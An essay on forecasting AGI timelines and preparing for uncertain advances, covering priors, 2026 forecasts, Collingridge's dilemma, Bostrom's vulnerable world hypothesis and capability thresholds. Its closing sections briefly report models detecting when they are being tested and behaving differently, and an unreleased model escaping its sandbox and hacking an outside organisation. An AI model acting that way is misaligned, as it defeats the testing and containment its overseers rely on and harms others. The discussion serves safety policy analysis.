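Suppose a forecaster is sure that known methods are enough and expects AGI between 15 and 25 years from now, with every date in that range equally likely. The forecaster then admits some ignorance and gives this view only a 60 per cent chance. Another 20 per cent goes to an unknown shortcut that would bring AGI within the next 15 years, again with every date equally likely. The last 20 per cent goes to the possibility that AGI needs a missing part, which nobody will find for 25 years and which then has a 1 in 50 chance of being found each year. The chance of AGI within ten years rises from zero to 13 per cent, and the chance that it still hasn't arrived after thirty years rises from zero to 18 per cent.

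The whole forecast would move earlier or later only if there were a reason to think that shortcuts are more likely than missing parts, or the reverse. People on both sides have still tried to argue from ignorance alone.

#### Arguments for "soon"

A breakthrough that nobody can see coming might happen tomorrow, so an early date can't be ruled out. That is little reason to expect one, though. At a hazard rate of 1 in 50 a year, the chance of the breakthrough happening in any given month is about 1 in 600.

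A reader commenting on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, an online post introducing Davidson's work, suggests treating ourselves as a random sample of all the people who will ever wonder when AGI will arrive. If their number doubles every five years until AGI arrives, half of them will live through the last five years before its arrival, so we should expect to be near the end of that period of waiting.

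The conclusion depends on whom we count. If the number of people asking stayed constant, we would be equally likely to be at any point in the wait, and after 70 years there would be an even chance of waiting at least another 70. The argument also holds only if interest keeps growing until AGI arrives. Interest in AI has surged and collapsed before, and people asking during an earlier surge would have wrongly reached the same conclusion.

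#### Arguments for "not for a long time"

Nobody knows how to build AGI, and someone who doesn't know what is missing can't know how long it will take to find. Many people nonetheless conclude from this ignorance that AGI must be far off. Wilbur Wright expected to wait 50 years for powered flight about two years before he achieved it.

Others point out that the field has been trying for seventy years without success. Under Laplace's rule, this lowers the chance of success in the next year from 1/2 to 1/72, but most of that drop only corrects an absurd starting point. With Davidson's central value, the chance falls only from 1/300 to 1/370. He concluded that anyone who put the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5 per cent must have expected from the outset that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. The record of failure can't justify that expectation.

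A third argument is that AGI needs several breakthroughs. Suppose they must come in order and that each has a hazard rate of 1 in 10 a year once the previous one has arrived. The chance of finishing within ten years is then 63 per cent if one breakthrough remains, 26 per cent if two remain and 8 per cent if three remain. Someone who knows that three remain therefore has a good reason to expect a later date, while someone who thinks one, two and three equally likely should put the chance at about 33 per cent. Davidson tried models of this kind and found that they gave a very low chance of success in the early years. After a few decades, however, their probabilities were within a factor of two of those from his simpler model, because by then the last step might be the only one left.

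Vinge imagined being asked in 2050 to write an essay on why it had been obvious all along that the Singularity could not happen. He expected most analysts then to agree that it had been obvious. His own proposed explanation, Murphy's Counterpoint, at least involves an obstacle that people can look for now.

### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasters who follow AI closely rely on much more than the number of years without success. In November, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, made one of the year's boldest forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance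 that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given the first milestone only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an index that combines many tests. From October 2025 they gained about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

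METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra speed. Since 80 per cent of 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

Davidson's model leaves out direct evidence of this kind, but the evidence comes from one company, and outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year before. METR's figure is narrower, because it measures scores on tests that mostly have clear goals and checkable answers. A model can improve quickly on such tests without improving as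 fast at choosing which research to do.

The group's own model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Suppose 4 per cent was a fair starting point, and METR's method was certain to detect a real speed-up of that size but had a 10 per cent chance of reporting one that had not happened. The probability that the speed-up was real would be 0.04/(0.04 + 0.96 × 0.1), or about 29 per cent. Lifland's team instead decided that their model had been wrong, and looked for the reasons without reaching firm conclusions. They may well be right about the model, which had known weaknesses. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had themselves criticised its original method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, because it relied on how long a coding task AI could complete and nobody knew what length would amount to full automation.

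They also tried several simpler extrapolations, which put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their old model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. All of these methods assume that recent trends will continue or accelerate, without specifying any future invention. They therefore give little weight to the possibility that a necessary part is missing and nobody has thought of it.

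Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a risk of AI taking over within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. The forecasters who moved their dates were responding to the same METR report, so their agreement adds less support than independent forecasts would.

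Kokotajlo and Lifland have also changed their dates, pushing them later during 2025 and bringing them forward again in early 2026, as FutureSearch notes. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Yet *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that measured progress was running at only about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75. Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but revisions this large suggest that a single date conveys too much confidence.

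#### The expert panel

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a very different forecast from a survey conducted in April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

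The condition makes these dates look earlier than they are. Multiplying the probabilities by 80 per cent gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the overall chance reaches one half only in the late 2050s. The question is also about when most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, so the answers include any delay in recognising it.

The panel's dates rest on individual judgement instead of a shared model. In the project's first three surveys, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each and wrote more than 460,000 words of reasons in total, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Using judgement lets experts account for unknown obstacles that an extrapolation misses, but it's hard to tell how they weighed those obstacles.

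Some evidence suggests that the panel was too cautious. It predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would be able to complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. By 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel also gave its dates six months before METR's report on Anthropic.

| Forecast | What it predicts | Result | Main basis |
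|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, from 1956 | AGI | 12% in the ten years from 2026 | Years without success |
| Davidson, 2021 | AGI | 8% by 2036 | Past technologies, and growth in research and computing |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Agreement that AGI exists | About 20% by 2039 | Individual judgement |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | An estimated speed-up at one company |

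Definitions explain part of the gap between the last two rows. The panel's AGI has to be on sale, affordable and widely acknowledged. It is also much broader than a superhuman AI researcher, but no more demanding than being better than top experts at virtually everything. The larger difference is how much weight recent acceleration has in each forecast. The panel's 20 per cent by 2039 implies a constant hazard rate of about 1 in 60 a year, while even 35 per cent before 2028 implies a rate more than twenty times as high.

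The end of 2027 will partly test the two forecasts, if companies don't slow down. Suppose someone trusts both equally, and takes the first to mean a 50 per cent chance of expert-beating AI by then and the second to mean about 2 per cent. If it arrives, their confidence in the first forecast should rise from 50 to about 96 per cent. If it doesn't, their confidence should fall only to about 34 per cent, because the first forecast also gave a 50 per cent chance that it wouldn't arrive by then.

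## Preparing without knowing which advance will matter

A government preparing for a decisive advance can't simply wait to learn which forecast was right, because a technology becomes harder to change as it spreads. In *The social control of technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge called this the *dilemma of control*. While a technology is new, a government could steer it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are obvious, industries and habits have grown up around it and "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge put it in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

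Refrigerator makers adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 because, unlike earlier refrigerants, they were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. By then, makers of refrigerators, aerosols and foam worldwide relied on CFCs. Everyone in the refrigeration business knew that CFCs were important, but the dilemma concerns the consequences of an advance, so it would remain even if people could always tell which advance would matter.

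The dilemma is real, but control is still possible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews several decades of experience and finds that regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. For example, chemists already know what an engine's exhaust gases do, even if the engine works on a new principle. Regulators struggled with newly discovered kinds of harm, with effects that depended on how people responded, and with capabilities too broad to define clearly. General AI poses at least the last of these problems.

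Collingridge thought the answer was to make decisions that are easy to correct, not to predict better. People should be able to discover a mistake quickly and undo it at little cost. Genus and Stirling list some of his methods, such as keeping several technologies available and preferring many small installations to a few very large ones. He also thought planners could avoid big mistakes by studying similar decisions, even if they knew little about the technology in question. For example, a network of huge, specialised plants will be hard to change whatever its faults turn out to be.

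### Waiting for a sign that everyone accepts

Another response is to wait until the danger is clear and then act quickly. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that this would fail for AGI because no sign would convince everyone in time. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. If people in groups had acted independently, at least one member of a group of three would have reported it about 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.25³), but only three of the eight groups did.

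Yudkowsky thinks the students feared looking foolish. A fire alarm helps, in his view, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels embarrassed to leave. He expected AI to produce plenty of smoke but no alarm, for several reasons:

- The tasks that machines master first are often those whose difficulty people had overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned that chess was easier to automate than they had thought, and not much about general intelligence.
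- Researchers judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work feels. But work at the frontier always feels hard, even though tools improve so fast that a student could do in a week what the whole field had barely managed five years earlier.
- The date depends on what the leading project knows, and most experts don't work there.

At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that programs would not reach 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Programs came close to 90 per cent in 2019, so the forecast seems to have held narrowly.

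Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who waits for general agreement before working on AI safety will start too late. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if we learned that aliens would land in thirty years, we would begin preparing now. The lack of an alarm doesn't establish this by itself, because useful early work must also be possible. Yudkowsky cited research agendas that he thought met this condition.

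Grace (2021), who also led the study of sudden jumps in technological trends, agrees that embarrassment makes people less cautious but doubts that alarms usually solve this problem. People often ignore real fire alarms, and those who leave may do so because someone in authority expects them to or because the noise is unbearable. Grace thinks concern usually builds gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk looking silly. Her examples include the ozone layer and recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, which concerned a few biologists before the others.

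The ozone case mostly supports her. American regulators banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978, and governments signed a treaty to cooperate on the problem in March 1985, two months before British scientists announced the hole over Antarctica. The announcement was the closest thing to an alarm, and it may still have helped, since binding cuts followed in 1987.

A reader commenting on *Beyond fire alarms*, a repost of Grace's essay, objected that the lack of alarms is the problem, and pointed to Covid and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Covid is not a clear example, because the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and many governments did little until March. Governments had an alarm but had not agreed what to do when it sounded. Grace's most useful point is that people build alarms, and decide what they mean, before a fire starts.

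Events since 2017 support part of each argument. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists earlier proposals for a sign that AGI was near, including winning at Go, passing a Turing test and driving cars. Machines have now done all of these without producing wide agreement that AGI must be close. ChatGPT, however, did draw many more people's attention to AI safety. *Pulling the Fire Alarm* describes one person's decision in 2026 that the moment had come, based partly on an employer's instruction to stop writing code by hand and partly on an AI model's solution to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. That October, Clark and Quiggin still disagreed about whether the Singularity had begun or been postponed. Yet California had passed a law on advanced AI in 2025 without waiting for the question to be settled, which is closer to what Grace would expect.

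### When a single invention could be catastrophic

Correcting mistakes and building up concern gradually both depend on people surviving the first mistake. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

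Bostrom's hypothesis is that at least one possible technology would by default devastate civilisation, given today's limited policing, weak global government and wide range of human motives. He leaves open whether this is true. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists in 1933 could not have ruled this out, and he thinks we were lucky that bombs turned out to need material that is very hard to produce.

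If each invention independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a black ball, a thousand inventions would carry a risk of about 9.5 per cent. Nobody knows the real chance, and our survival so far is weaker evidence that it is low than it seems, because nobody would be left to record the outcome if we had not survived.

The 1954 test of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb shows how experts can miss a danger in something they are studying closely. American scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute. The other contributed too, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1942, physicists had calculated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom remarks that we were lucky the mistake came in the later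 calculation instead.

#### The remedies and their dangers

Bostrom thinks the only remedies that would work against most black balls are policing good enough to stop almost any individual from causing mass destruction and a global authority able to restrain states. He describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers investigate. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1 per cent of world output.

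The main objection is that such a system could itself produce an irreversible disaster. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, opposes the system because it would make totalitarian regimes more likely, including ones that nobody could ever remove. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a captured world government might end political progress, but he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these risks. The objection seems strong, since the black ball is hypothetical and governments have often abused surveillance.

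Surveillance also depends on recognising which behaviour is dangerous. Officers and software could flag people assembling glass, metal and batteries once somebody had discovered what the combination does, but the first person to try it would look like any other hobbyist. Surveillance would not have helped with Castle Bravo, because the people in charge did not know about the danger themselves.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that oppression may create people who want to destroy civilisation, so surveillance could increase the number of such people. The effect is named after a character in a Chinese novel, which is not evidence of how often it happens. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, identify the black balls (those that would destroy civilisation) and leave them undeveloped. He compares the mapmaker to a car mechanic, who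 can find a fault without knowing every part in detail. But a mechanic works on a finished car, whereas a complete map of technology would have to include ideas that nobody has had. A partial map is possible, as Szilard's early work on chain reactions shows.

Bostrom also recommends *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He admits that this makes sense only if people have some clue, before a technology is invented, about whether it will be dangerous.

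### Measures that help whichever advance comes

Some precautions are useful even when nobody knows which advance will matter. Spare hospital capacity helps in a natural epidemic and in an attack with an engineered virus. Secure computer systems resist attacks by both criminals and AI systems, and protecting whistleblowers can expose many kinds of hidden danger.

The best evidence for general precautions comes from nuclear power and aviation. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, engineers in both industries could not reliably predict how a serious accident would unfold, so they added several layers of protection, in equipment, procedures and training, to make it unlikely that one failure would lead to another. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, so little radiation reached the public that the projected number of deaths was zero. But these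 industries had a limited number of sites, run by technically competent organisations, and everyone accepted that they were dangerous. Layers of protection are harder to build around software that anyone can copy.

*Robust decision making*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, is a way to choose among such measures when nobody can agree on the probabilities. Planners look for a measure that does tolerably well across many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them:

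1. List the available measures and a wide range of futures, including unlikely ones.
2. Work out how well each measure does in each future.
3. Find the futures in which a promising measure does badly, and try to change the measure to cope with them.
4. Compare the revised measures, often by their *regret*, which is how much worse a measure does in some future than the best available measure would have done.

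The US Bureau of Reclamation used this approach in its 2012 study of the Colorado River, where nobody could say how much water there would be in fifty years. That problem was easier in one important way than preparing for an unknown advance, because planners knew which quantity was uncertain. The method can test a measure only against futures that somebody has thought to include.

### Scanning for candidates

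Scanning aims to produce a list of candidates early enough for targeted measures. A 2024 study by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, examined how 79 programme managers at seven American agencies find promising research. Together, the agencies account for more than 90 per cent of federal spending on basic and applied research. According to the summary in *Keeping Pace with the Frontier* (Murdick and Klavans, 2026), the managers relied mostly on conferences, workshops, published papers and conversations with colleagues. National lists of critical technologies use labels such as "artificial intelligence", which are too broad to show which line of work matters.

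These habits have some merit, since people at conferences hear about results before anyone publishes them. But they are hard to check, because nobody records which candidates the managers considered and rejected.

US intelligence agencies took a more systematic approach with FUSE, the programme whose accuracy threshold Klavans and Boyack later passed in most fields. From 2011 to 2017 it paid several teams to detect research areas that were about to grow exceptionally fast, but none fully met its targets in that time. Murdick and Klavans now use an updated map of about 100,000 research communities to estimate how often others will cite each one's work. Their model explains 67 to 73 per cent of the variation in citations per paper. It explained 60 per cent when they applied the formulas from the 2021 map to the 2018 map. This is a useful check but not a forecast, because the formulas came from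 the later map.

Murdick and Klavans say their model can separate promising areas from unpromising ones but can't forecast individual breakthroughs. Research communities also break up quickly. In 2018 one community was using a kind of neural network to edit images. By 2021 it had split into groups working on video repair, biometric security and other problems, so a regulator using a 2018 list of communities would have been watching one that no longer existed.

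### What better detection is worth

An invented example shows when a list of candidates is worth acting on. Suppose one of 100 known lines of research will produce a decisive advance, and the expected loss without precautions is 50. A general measure costs 10 and removes 30 per cent of the loss, whichever line proves decisive. A targeted measure costs 2 per line and removes 80 per cent of the loss, but only if it covers the decisive line. Planners can cover all 100 lines or a shortlist of 10 that has an even chance of including the right one.

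| Measure | Cost | Average loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Targeted, all 100 candidates | 200 | 40 | −160 |
| Targeted, shortlist of 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The shortlist is five times as likely to include the decisive candidate as 10 candidates picked at random, but acting on it only breaks even. A shortlist of k candidates with a probability q of including the decisive one has a net gain of 40q − 2k, so a shortlist of 10 beats the general measure only when q is above 62.5 per cent. If a better detector could achieve the same 50 per cent chance with five candidates, the net gain would be 10, twice that of the general measure.

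Timing matters as much as accuracy. Suppose planners get the original shortlist earlier, when each targeted measure costs 1 instead of 2. The net gain rises from zero to 10, although the list is no better. Now suppose they wait until they have just two candidates and are 90 per cent sure that one of them is decisive. If industries already depend on both, each measure might cost 5 and remove only 20 per cent of the loss. The planners would then spend 10 to save an expected 9. This illustrates Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology becomes harder to control as people learn more about its effects.

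The averages don't show how badly the shortlist can fail. For each choice, the next table gives the sum of the planners' spending and the remaining loss, along with the largest regret.

| Choice | Shortlist includes the decisive advance | Shortlist misses it | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| General measure | 45 | 45 | 15 |
| Targeted, shortlist of 10 | 30 | 70 | 25 |
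| Targeted, all 100 candidates | 210 | 210 | 180 |

The general measure has the smallest maximum regret, so someone who distrusted the even chance would still have a reason to choose it.

A larger loss changes which option is best. If the expected loss were 500 and the costs stayed the same, covering all 100 candidates would gain 200 on average, compared with 180 for the shortlist and 140 for the general measure. Bostrom proposes such sweeping remedies because the losses from his "black balls" would be so large. These figures hold only if the decisive advance is among the 100 candidates. If it depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, only the general measure still works, because the other two target known candidates.

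### Acting on measured performance

A *capability threshold* is a measured level of performance at which developers begin agreed precautions, whatever method produced that performance. Developers decide what an AI system would have to be able to do to cause serious harm, devise tests for those abilities, and choose the test result that triggers extra safeguards. They therefore don't have to guess which research will make AI dangerous. In Grace's terms, they build an alarm and agree beforehand how to respond to it.

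Anthropic published the first version of its framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is whether a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security and filtering for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a similar threshold. Anthropic did not have to identify which change in training had made the model more capable. But its tests could not show clearly whether the model had reached the threshold, so the company had to decide how much doubt justified the stricter measures.

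Governments have begun to require such frameworks. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and incident reports within 72 hours. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. SB 53 requires a framework to describe the developer's thresholds, but the developer chooses them. The incident reports and whistleblower protections are general measures that are useful even if the thresholds are badly chosen.

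SB 53 also has a threshold based on the computation used to train a model, rather than on what the model can do. It covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If an unexpected new training method were ten times as efficient, a new company could use 10²⁵ calculations to build a model as capable as one trained at the threshold today, and stay outside the law.

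A threshold also has to lead to action. Anthropic's original framework committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if less careful competitors carried on. This worry is reasonable and applies to any company in a race. A threshold may therefore matter least when a model crosses it by a wide margin, because the company then has the most to lose by stopping. A rule that bound all the leading developers would remove this reason not to pause, though it would need enforcement across borders.

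### Whether the tests can keep up

Because testing and preparing safeguards take time, a developer has to set its threshold for adding safeguards below the dangerous level. Suppose it tests its models every three months and needs another three months to put safeguards in place. A model could cross the threshold just after a test, so the safeguards might not be ready until six months later. If some measured ability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 in that time, so the threshold has to be about a third of the dangerous level.

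If AI speeds up research and the doubling time falls to two months, the factor rises to 8. Doubling the pace squares the margin the developer needs. With a larger margin, precautions begin earlier and more often turn out to be unnecessary, so companies are less willing to accept them. The same problem affects outside checks, because an ability that doubled every two months would grow by a factor of about 2.4 during a study as long as METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic.

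Developers can shorten the delay by testing models during training, automating some of the tests, and preparing safeguards before they are needed. These steps help when progress is fast but steady, but they don't help much with a sudden jump like the one in superconductors. No realistic schedule would be fast enough for Vinge's 100-hour takeoff.

A test also measures only what the testers manage to get a model to do. If somebody later finds a better way to prompt it, or connects it to new tools, the model can cross a threshold without further training. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and may behave differently. Repeating the tests after release catches some of these changes, but a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

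Testing before release may come too late. Developers use new models internally first, including for AI research, so a model could affect the pace of progress before the public knows it exists. *Pulling the Fire Alarm* describes an unreleased model that used several previously unknown security flaws to escape its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then hacked an outside organisation. A threshold that applied only at release would not have prevented this. Developers would also need a threshold for internal use, and would have to test models against it before giving them access to anything that matters.
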